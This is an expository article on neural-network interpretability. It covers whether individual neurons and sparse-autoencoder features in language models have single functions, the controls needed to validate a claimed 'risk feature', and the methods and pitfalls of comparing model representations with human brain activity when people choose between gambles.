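In October, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposed in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers had misread the evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, one of his examples is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars. He now thinks it was detecting a V shape common to both. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. About 7% have two related functions, and he does not yet understand 2% to 4%.

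These percentages depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". He regards this as one job that has branched out. Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about brain regions. Pessoa describes a proposal that a region active for both written words and animal shapes has a single function if the description is abstract enough. A neuron that responded to "risk", then to casinos, then to insurance might count as having one job, and "risk" would be a fair label for it, even though the neuron would not measure the variance of a gamble.

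Other work supports parts of Cammarata's argument. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that a circuit made of neurons can be as sparse as one made of SAE features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Given short descriptions of the neurons, a language model could distinguish passages where a neuron was active from random text with 95% accuracy. But random text makes this an easy test. The description "gambling" would pass if the neuron responded to casino words, and only closely matched passages could show whether the neuron responded to anything more specific.

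*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. It reports that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for both a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. The combination looks arbitrary, but in both cases the neuron adds "John", the name they share. The neuron's automatic label, which is based on the text that activates it, does not mention John.

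It may be better to choose units by their effects as well as by the text that activates them. Shone and Dunlap tried this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). The neurons they chose steered models about as well as trained methods did. These neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Researchers could select SAE features in the same way, and a risk feature chosen for its effect on bets would have at least some connection with behaviour.

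Some researchers doubt that neurons make models much easier to understand. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in prediction error within 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Even if each neuron is easy to understand, a decision about a bet may involve too many of them to follow.

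The Anthropic interpretability team has moved away from trying to break models down completely into understandable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that the team now focuses on nearer-term safety work, such as finding out why a model misbehaved.

### Controls for a claimed risk feature

Neurons need the same controls as features, because a neuron can also be active in too many safe games or stand out by chance among hundreds of thousands of others.

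| Control | What failure would suggest |
|---|---|
| Report how often the feature is active in risky and in safe choices, and how common risky choices are | The feature gives too many false alarms to support the claim |
| Choose the feature on some games and test it on others, correcting for the number searched | It stood out by chance |
| Use matched texts: gambles without risk words, and risk words without a gamble | It tracks vocabulary or topic |
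| Compare it with the balance, the length of the game and the odds in the prompt | It tracks something simpler than risk |
| Repeat the search on a network with random weights, and with shuffled outcomes | The method finds "risk features" where there are none |
| Repeat it with a partly random SAE, and with an SAE trained from a different random start | The feature owes little to what the SAE learned |
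| Change the feature's activity within its normal range, and compare with random changes of the same size | Choices do not depend on it |

A feature may be real even if a second SAE has no match for it, since each SAE may find only some of the model's true directions. It may also be real if a partly random SAE does have a match, because a partly trained network can sometimes find real features. The matched texts and the change in activity are more direct tests of what the feature tracks and does.

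The label should also be no broader than the tests support. If a feature's activity rises with the variance of gambles described in different words, "variance" is a reasonable label. If raising the feature's activity also makes the model turn down high-variance gambles, "contributes to avoiding variance" is reasonable too. The label "fear of losing" would need evidence that separates fear from every other reason to turn down a gamble, which none of these controls can provide.

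## What a sound comparison between brains and models requires

A feature could pass all of these controls and still have little in common with the variance signals in the human brain. A model and a brain can be similar in several ways, and evidence for one kind of similarity does not establish the others.

### Five grades of similarity

| Similarity | Evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
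| Shared name | Researchers use the same word for both | Whether anything else is shared |
| Shared behaviour | People and models make the same choices between the same gambles | Whether they reach those choices in the same way |
| Shared tuning | A signal in each follows the same variable, such as variance | Whether the rest of the activity is similar |
| Shared geometry | Gambles that produce similar activity in one system also do so in the other | Whether that activity affects choices |
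| Shared causal role | Changing the signal has the same specific effect on choices in both | Whether the parts are alike |

The "dopamine neurons" in language models roughly track prediction errors, as the brain cells of the same name do, but no experiment has shown that they play the role dopamine plays in the brain.

Identical behaviour can come from different signals. Faced with the four options worth $20 on average, one agent calculates the variance of each and applies the mean-variance rule with b = 0.01. Another agent replaces each payoff x with x − 0.01x² and averages the results, without ever calculating a variance. For gamble C, $60 becomes 24 and −$20 becomes −24, so the average is zero.

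| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that calculates variance | 20 | 16 | 4 | 11 |
| Agent that does not | 16 | 12 | 0 | 7 |

The second agent's values are always 4 lower, so the two agents make the same choices among these options, but a researcher would find a variance signal in only one agent. Gambles with different expected values (EV) could distinguish the agents, because the gap between the agents' values is 0.01 × EV².

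A model and a brain region can share tuning to one signal, such as variance, and still differ in their overall responses to gambles. Variance might explain most of the differences between the model's responses to a set of gambles but only a small part of the differences between the brain region's, perhaps because the region also responds to colours on the screen. Two gambles with similar variance could then produce similar activity in the model and very different activity in the brain region.

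Research on vision shows why similar activity does not establish a shared causal role. Several studies had found that the early layers of image-recognition networks best matched early visual areas, and later layers best matched later areas. In a stricter test, Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, translated recorded brain activity into the format of a network layer, replaced the layer's own activity with it, and checked whether the network still recognised the object. For every visual area, including the early areas that had resembled early layers, the network recognised objects best when the brain activity was put into a later layer.

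### Why a shared computation does not need shared anatomy

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, recommend a framework that David Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed for the brain in 1976. The framework separates three levels of explanation: what a system computes and why, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. The two agents above solve the same problem with different algorithms, and either algorithm could run on neurons or on a computer chip. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. A model could therefore trade off expected value against variance as people do without any part that resembles the insula.

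A claim such as "layer 20 is the model's insula" needs its own argument. Vilas and colleagues note that even within the brain, parts and functions rarely correspond one to one. Vision researchers at least knew the rough order of the visual areas, so they could check the layers against it. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) points out that language research has no such standard.

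Attempts to match model layers to language areas have given inconsistent results. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) analysed scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. They used each of the 12 layers of a multilingual language model to predict activity in 416 brain regions. In most regions, most pairs of layers predicted activity about equally well. Where one layer did best, there was no consistent progression from early layers in sensory areas to late layers in higher areas, and the pattern differed between languages.

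Matching layers to regions is even harder to justify for risk, because the striatum and the anterior insula both respond to variance but are not known to be successive stages of a single process.

### From a signal to a mechanism

Hu and colleagues set out six principles for moving from an observation about a network to a claim about how it works. Applied to risk, they are:

- Measurement shapes every conclusion. A sparse autoencoder and a probe can give different pictures of the same model, so a result may depend on the tool.
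- The unit of explanation is a hypothesis. Finding a risk feature does not show that the model organises its choices around single features.
- Information can be present without being used. A probe may recover the variance even if the model ignores it.
- Causal relevance is not the same as a causal role. If removing a direction changes the bets, it could carry variance, expected value or a general pull towards gambling.
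- Knowing what each part does is not enough. Researchers also need to know how the parts depend on one another.
- A good explanation should identify what stays the same across different training runs, tasks and models.

In mice, each side of a motor area in the brain can restore the other's activity after a brief disruption. Neurons on both sides become active before a planned movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. A language model might have a similar backup, in which case removing one variance signal would have little effect even if the model normally used it.

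Hu and colleagues cite work in which individual features differed between sparse autoencoders trained from different random starts, while the larger subspaces they covered were reproducible. A feature that does not recur in a second autoencoder for the same model is a poor candidate for a counterpart in the brain, and a subspace or an algorithm may be a better one.

Even a well-understood mechanism in a model provides only hypotheses about anything outside the model. The model may solve a problem differently from the brain, so Hu and colleagues say that confirming such a hypothesis requires independent evidence, such as new behavioural experiments or measurements.

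### Comparing geometry

The most common way to compare geometry is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe in three steps. A researcher first records a pattern of activity for each stimulus, either across the voxels in a brain region or across the numbers in a model's layer. The researcher then calculates how much each pair of patterns differs, for example with:

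dᵢⱼ = 1 − corr(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the pattern for gamble i, and corr is the correlation across voxels or numbers. The values for all pairs form a dissimilarity matrix. The last step is to compare the brain's matrix with the model's:

RSA score = rank correlation between d(brain) and d(model), over all pairs of gambles

With this method, researchers don't have to decide which voxel corresponds to which number in the model. But the correlation in the first formula ignores the overall level of activity, so d would not change if higher variance raised the activity of every voxel in the insula by the same amount. Researchers looking for such a signal should use ordinary distances instead.

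RSA can also find a match that has nothing to do with risk. Suppose a brain region and a model layer both track only the size of the largest gain or loss in a gamble, which is $20 for A, $40 for B, $60 for C and $70 for D. The dissimilarity between two gambles is then the difference between these single numbers.

| Pair | Largest amount | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20 | 400 | 20 |
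| A and C | 40 | 1,600 | 40 |
| A and D | 50 | 900 | 30 |
| B and C | 20 | 1,200 | 20 |
| B and D | 30 | 500 | 10 |
| C and D | 10 | 700 | 10 |

The brain region and the model layer have identical matrices, so their RSA score is 1, although neither measures risk. The score would still be 0.69 if the brain region tracked standard deviation and the model tracked the largest amount, and 0.38 if the brain region tracked variance instead. Four gambles are also too few for a meaningful test. The usual check is to shuffle the stimulus labels, but four labels have only 24 orders, so even a perfect score has a p-value of about 0.04.

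A low score can also mislead. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compared small networks trained on different tasks and found that two networks that calculated whether a sum was odd or even looked less similar to each other than each did to a network that calculated something simpler. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, showed that symmetries among the stimuli can allow many codes that work equally well but have different matrices. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analysed networks simple enough to solve mathematically and found that RSA reliably reflected what they computed only when some constraint forced them into a unique representation.

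### Mapping features onto brain scans

Two studies from 2026 connect sparse-autoencoder features directly to brain activity. Both concern language comprehension, and neither involved gambling.

For Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, the data came from eight people who heard 200 sentences three times each in a high-resolution scanner. The researchers ran the same sentences through Gemma 2 2B and used its features to predict the response of each voxel. They also included each sentence's surprisal:

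surprisal = average of −log P(token)

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model assigned to a token before it appeared. Sentences with high surprisal are harder to process, so including surprisal in the comparison helps separate a response to difficulty from a response to content.

In voxels that respond more to difficult sentences, surprisal alone predicted activity as well as surprisal and features together. In voxels that respond to abstract or concrete content, the features improved the predictions. For example, a feature for scenery predicted lower activity in 156 of 160 voxels that prefer abstract sentences. Across the language network, the features improved predictions most in the temporal regions and did not improve them significantly in the middle frontal gyrus. Two other datasets showed a similar pattern.

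However, one of the two features that the regressions used most often seems to track how many tokens a sentence contains. The sentences all had the same number of words, so this feature probably reflects rare words, which the model splits into several tokens. It remained useful even when the regression included surprisal. In a study of gambles, a feature could similarly track the length or size of the numbers rather than risk.

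In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used scans of eight people who each listened to about six hours of stories, 27 in all. GPT-4 sorted the features of GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B into types, and two people checked a sample. Features for meaning predicted brain activity better than random sets of features with the same total variance. Before looking at the results, the researchers used three earlier lines of brain research to predict where each of five kinds of meaning would appear. They expected emotional content, for instance, in the anterior temporal lobe and part of the medial frontal lobe. The predicted and observed patterns had a rank correlation of 0.72.

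This result is more convincing than one from a search for any overlap because the predictions were fixed first. But it shows that the model and the brain are tuned to similar meanings, not that they share a causal role. Guo and colleagues replaced some of the features with their average values and found that the model's activations then predicted brain activity less well. This test changed the model but not the brain, and they say only that the result is consistent with a causal role.

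### The dispute over alignment scores

Both studies belong to a larger field in which researchers use a model's activations to predict brain activity and treat accurate predictions as a sign that the model and the brain are alike. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) criticise this practice in detail in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. They reanalysed three datasets used in an influential 2021 study, which had found that the models best at predicting the next word were also best at predicting brain activity.

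The earlier study had shuffled the data before splitting it into training and test sets, so sentences from one passage could end up in both. Brain activity changes slowly, so neighbouring moments resemble each other whatever the person is reading. Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that used no information about language and was based only on the similarity between nearby moments. With shuffled data, it predicted brain activity about as well as GPT-2 XL or better. When the researchers held out whole passages, the baseline's score fell to zero. GPT-2 XL still predicted some brain activity, but among models that use context, better next-word prediction was no longer associated with better brain prediction.

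Simple properties of the text explained most of what remained. Position in the text and word rate, plus fixed word vectors in one dataset, accounted for more than 80% of the brain activity that GPT-2 XL could explain. Position and word rate alone accounted for over 98% of what an untrained GPT-2 XL could explain. Some researchers had taken the untrained model's success as evidence that its architecture was brain-like.

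Studies disagree on whether using context helps models predict brain activity. Hadidi and colleagues found that models that use context did better than fixed word vectors, but Yang and colleagues found that fixed vectors did at least as well. Yang's group suggests that alignment may mostly reflect word meanings that brains and models both represent, which would not require a shared computation.

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applied a stricter standard. To pass, a model had to predict brain activity better than several controls, reproduce the pattern of similarities between brains, lose accuracy in specific places when a mechanism was removed, and come close to the agreement between brain recordings. None of the 146 comparisons passed. The similarity test was possible to pass in one dataset, where recordings from one session could pass it when compared with recordings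 from another. In another dataset, comparisons between people failed the test, so the models' failure there is less informative.

Nastase, who has worked on several studies of this kind, reviewed an earlier version of Hadidi and colleagues' paper in *Open reviews* (2025). He agreed that shuffling was a mistake but warned against dismissing the whole field, because most studies he checked had avoided it. The three datasets had only ten, five and five participants and used unusual materials, while studies with about 100 people had found the link with next-word prediction. The published paper limits its conclusions to the three datasets and reports that, of 28 studies using other data, only one shuffled its data.

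Other evidence suggests that alignment is more than an artefact. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) compared models with the same training objective but different data. Models trained on protein sequences had alignment scores of at most 0.03, while the weakest model trained on text scored 0.23. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained models to become less aligned with brain recordings, and these models did worse on language tests than comparison models.

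Defenders of the claim that language models align with brains have a good case that some of the alignment is real, but it is in language. *From Language to Cognition* (2025) links it more closely to knowledge of linguistic rules than to reasoning or knowledge of the world. A high alignment score measured while someone listens to a story is therefore weak evidence about whether a model weighs risks as a brain does.

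### A matched test for risk

A direct test would give people and models the same gambles. Suppose each gamble has two equally likely payoffs, m − s and m + s. Its expected value is m and its variance is s², so a researcher can set them independently:

| Expected value | Variance 100 | Variance 400 | Variance 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $30 or $50 | $20 or $60 | $10 or $70 |
| $60 | $50 or $70 | $40 or $80 | $30 or $90 |
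| $80 | $70 or $90 | $60 or $100 | $50 or $110 |

Nobody can lose money in these gambles and the odds never change, so a signal that follows variance cannot be following losses or the probability of winning. It could still be following the size of the numbers, because the larger payoff has a correlation of 0.89 with expected value and 0.44 with variance. Writing every gamble once in dollars and once in cents reduces these correlations to 0.20 and 0.10. A variance signal should be the same for "$30 or $90" as for "3,000 or 9,000 cents", whereas a signal for number size should change greatly. *Mapping the dynamics of visual feature coding* applied the same principle to vision, using 256 stimuli whose contrast, colour, spatial frequency and orientation were almost completely uncorrelated.

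The wording should also vary. Some versions could describe lotteries and others could describe the uncertain price of a crop, without using "risk", "bet" or "gamble".

People in a scanner and models would each choose between these gambles and various sure amounts, with each pair of options shown in both orders. The researchers would first estimate the risk attitude b for each person and model, since a model indifferent to variance has no risk aversion to explain.

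They would then look for signals that follow expected value and variance. The gap between the two payoffs is always 2s, so a signal for this gap would look like a variance signal. To tell them apart, the researchers could hold out the ten-card game and choose the brain region and the model direction using only the gambles in the table. The card game fixes the stakes at $1, so variance depends only on the odds, and a true variance signal should still trace an arch as the odds change.

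The analysis needs baselines to test whether something other than risk could explain a match between the model and the brain. These are the largest number in the text, the length of the text and a copy of the model with random weights. The analysis also needs an upper limit for the match, which researchers could estimate by splitting the participants into two groups and measuring how well one group's brain activity matches the other's, since a model can hardly be expected to match people better than they match each other.

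Researchers should also test their analysis on data for which they already know the right answer. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, did this with 20 vision models. They generated artificial answers from each model in turn and found that the same model did not always fit them best. For risk, researchers could simulate one brain that tracks variance and another that tracks number size, and see whether their method can tell them apart.

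In the last part of the test, the researchers halve the model's variance signal and measure how its choices change. In the rule for choosing between a gamble and a sure amount, variance lowers the log-odds of gambling by k × b × Var, where k is how closely choices follow value. Halving the signal should raise the log-odds by half that amount, so the increases in the three columns of the table should be in the ratio 1:4:9, whatever the expected value. If the choices depend on standard deviation instead, the ratio should be 1:2:3. If the intervention only makes the model more inclined to gamble, the increase should be the same in all three columns. The researchers should publish these predictions before running the experiment.

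Researchers cannot halve a signal so precisely in a human brain, but they can run a rougher test by using electrical stimulation or studying people with existing brain damage. If a region supplies the variance signal that makes people cautious, disrupting it should make them gamble more, with the largest increase in the high-variance column.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Choices match, but the model has no variance signal | Shared behaviour with a different algorithm |
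| The model's signal changes when dollars become cents | The signal depends on number size |
| A copy with random weights does equally well | The match comes from the prompt, not from anything the model learned |
| Signals in both follow variance across wordings, units and the card game | Shared tuning |
| The dissimilarity matrices match better than the controls and nearly as well as two groups of people | Shared geometry |
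| Disrupting the signal changes choices in the predicted way in people but not in the model | Shared tuning, but a different causal role |
| The predicted change occurs in both | Shared causal role |

### Could the likeness come from the text?

Language models learn from a great deal of human writing about risk, so a model that responds to gambles as a brain does may only have learned what people say about gambles. The experiment with protein sequences makes this plausible, since alignment almost vanished in models that had not learned from text.

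If the model's variance signal passed every test above, it would do the same job as the brain's, even if the model had learned it from human text. But a signal learned from human descriptions would not be independent evidence about why brains work this way. If a system that had never encountered human language developed the same signals, that would suggest they are a common solution to choosing under risk. Monkeys have neurons that respond to risk, so brains do not need text to develop such signals.

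Researchers could train a network on gambles alone, with rewards and no human writing, and look for the same signals. They could also use the difference between what people say about risk and what their brains respond to. Holzmeister and colleagues' participants judged risk mainly by the probability of loss, whereas brain activity in the card game followed variance, which rises and then falls as the odds improve. A model that learned about risk mainly from everyday talk should therefore have a signal for the probability of loss, which in the card game would fall in a straight line as the odds improved. Some of the training text also explains variance, so a signal that rose and then fell could still come from text, but a straight line would count against a match with the brain's variance signal.
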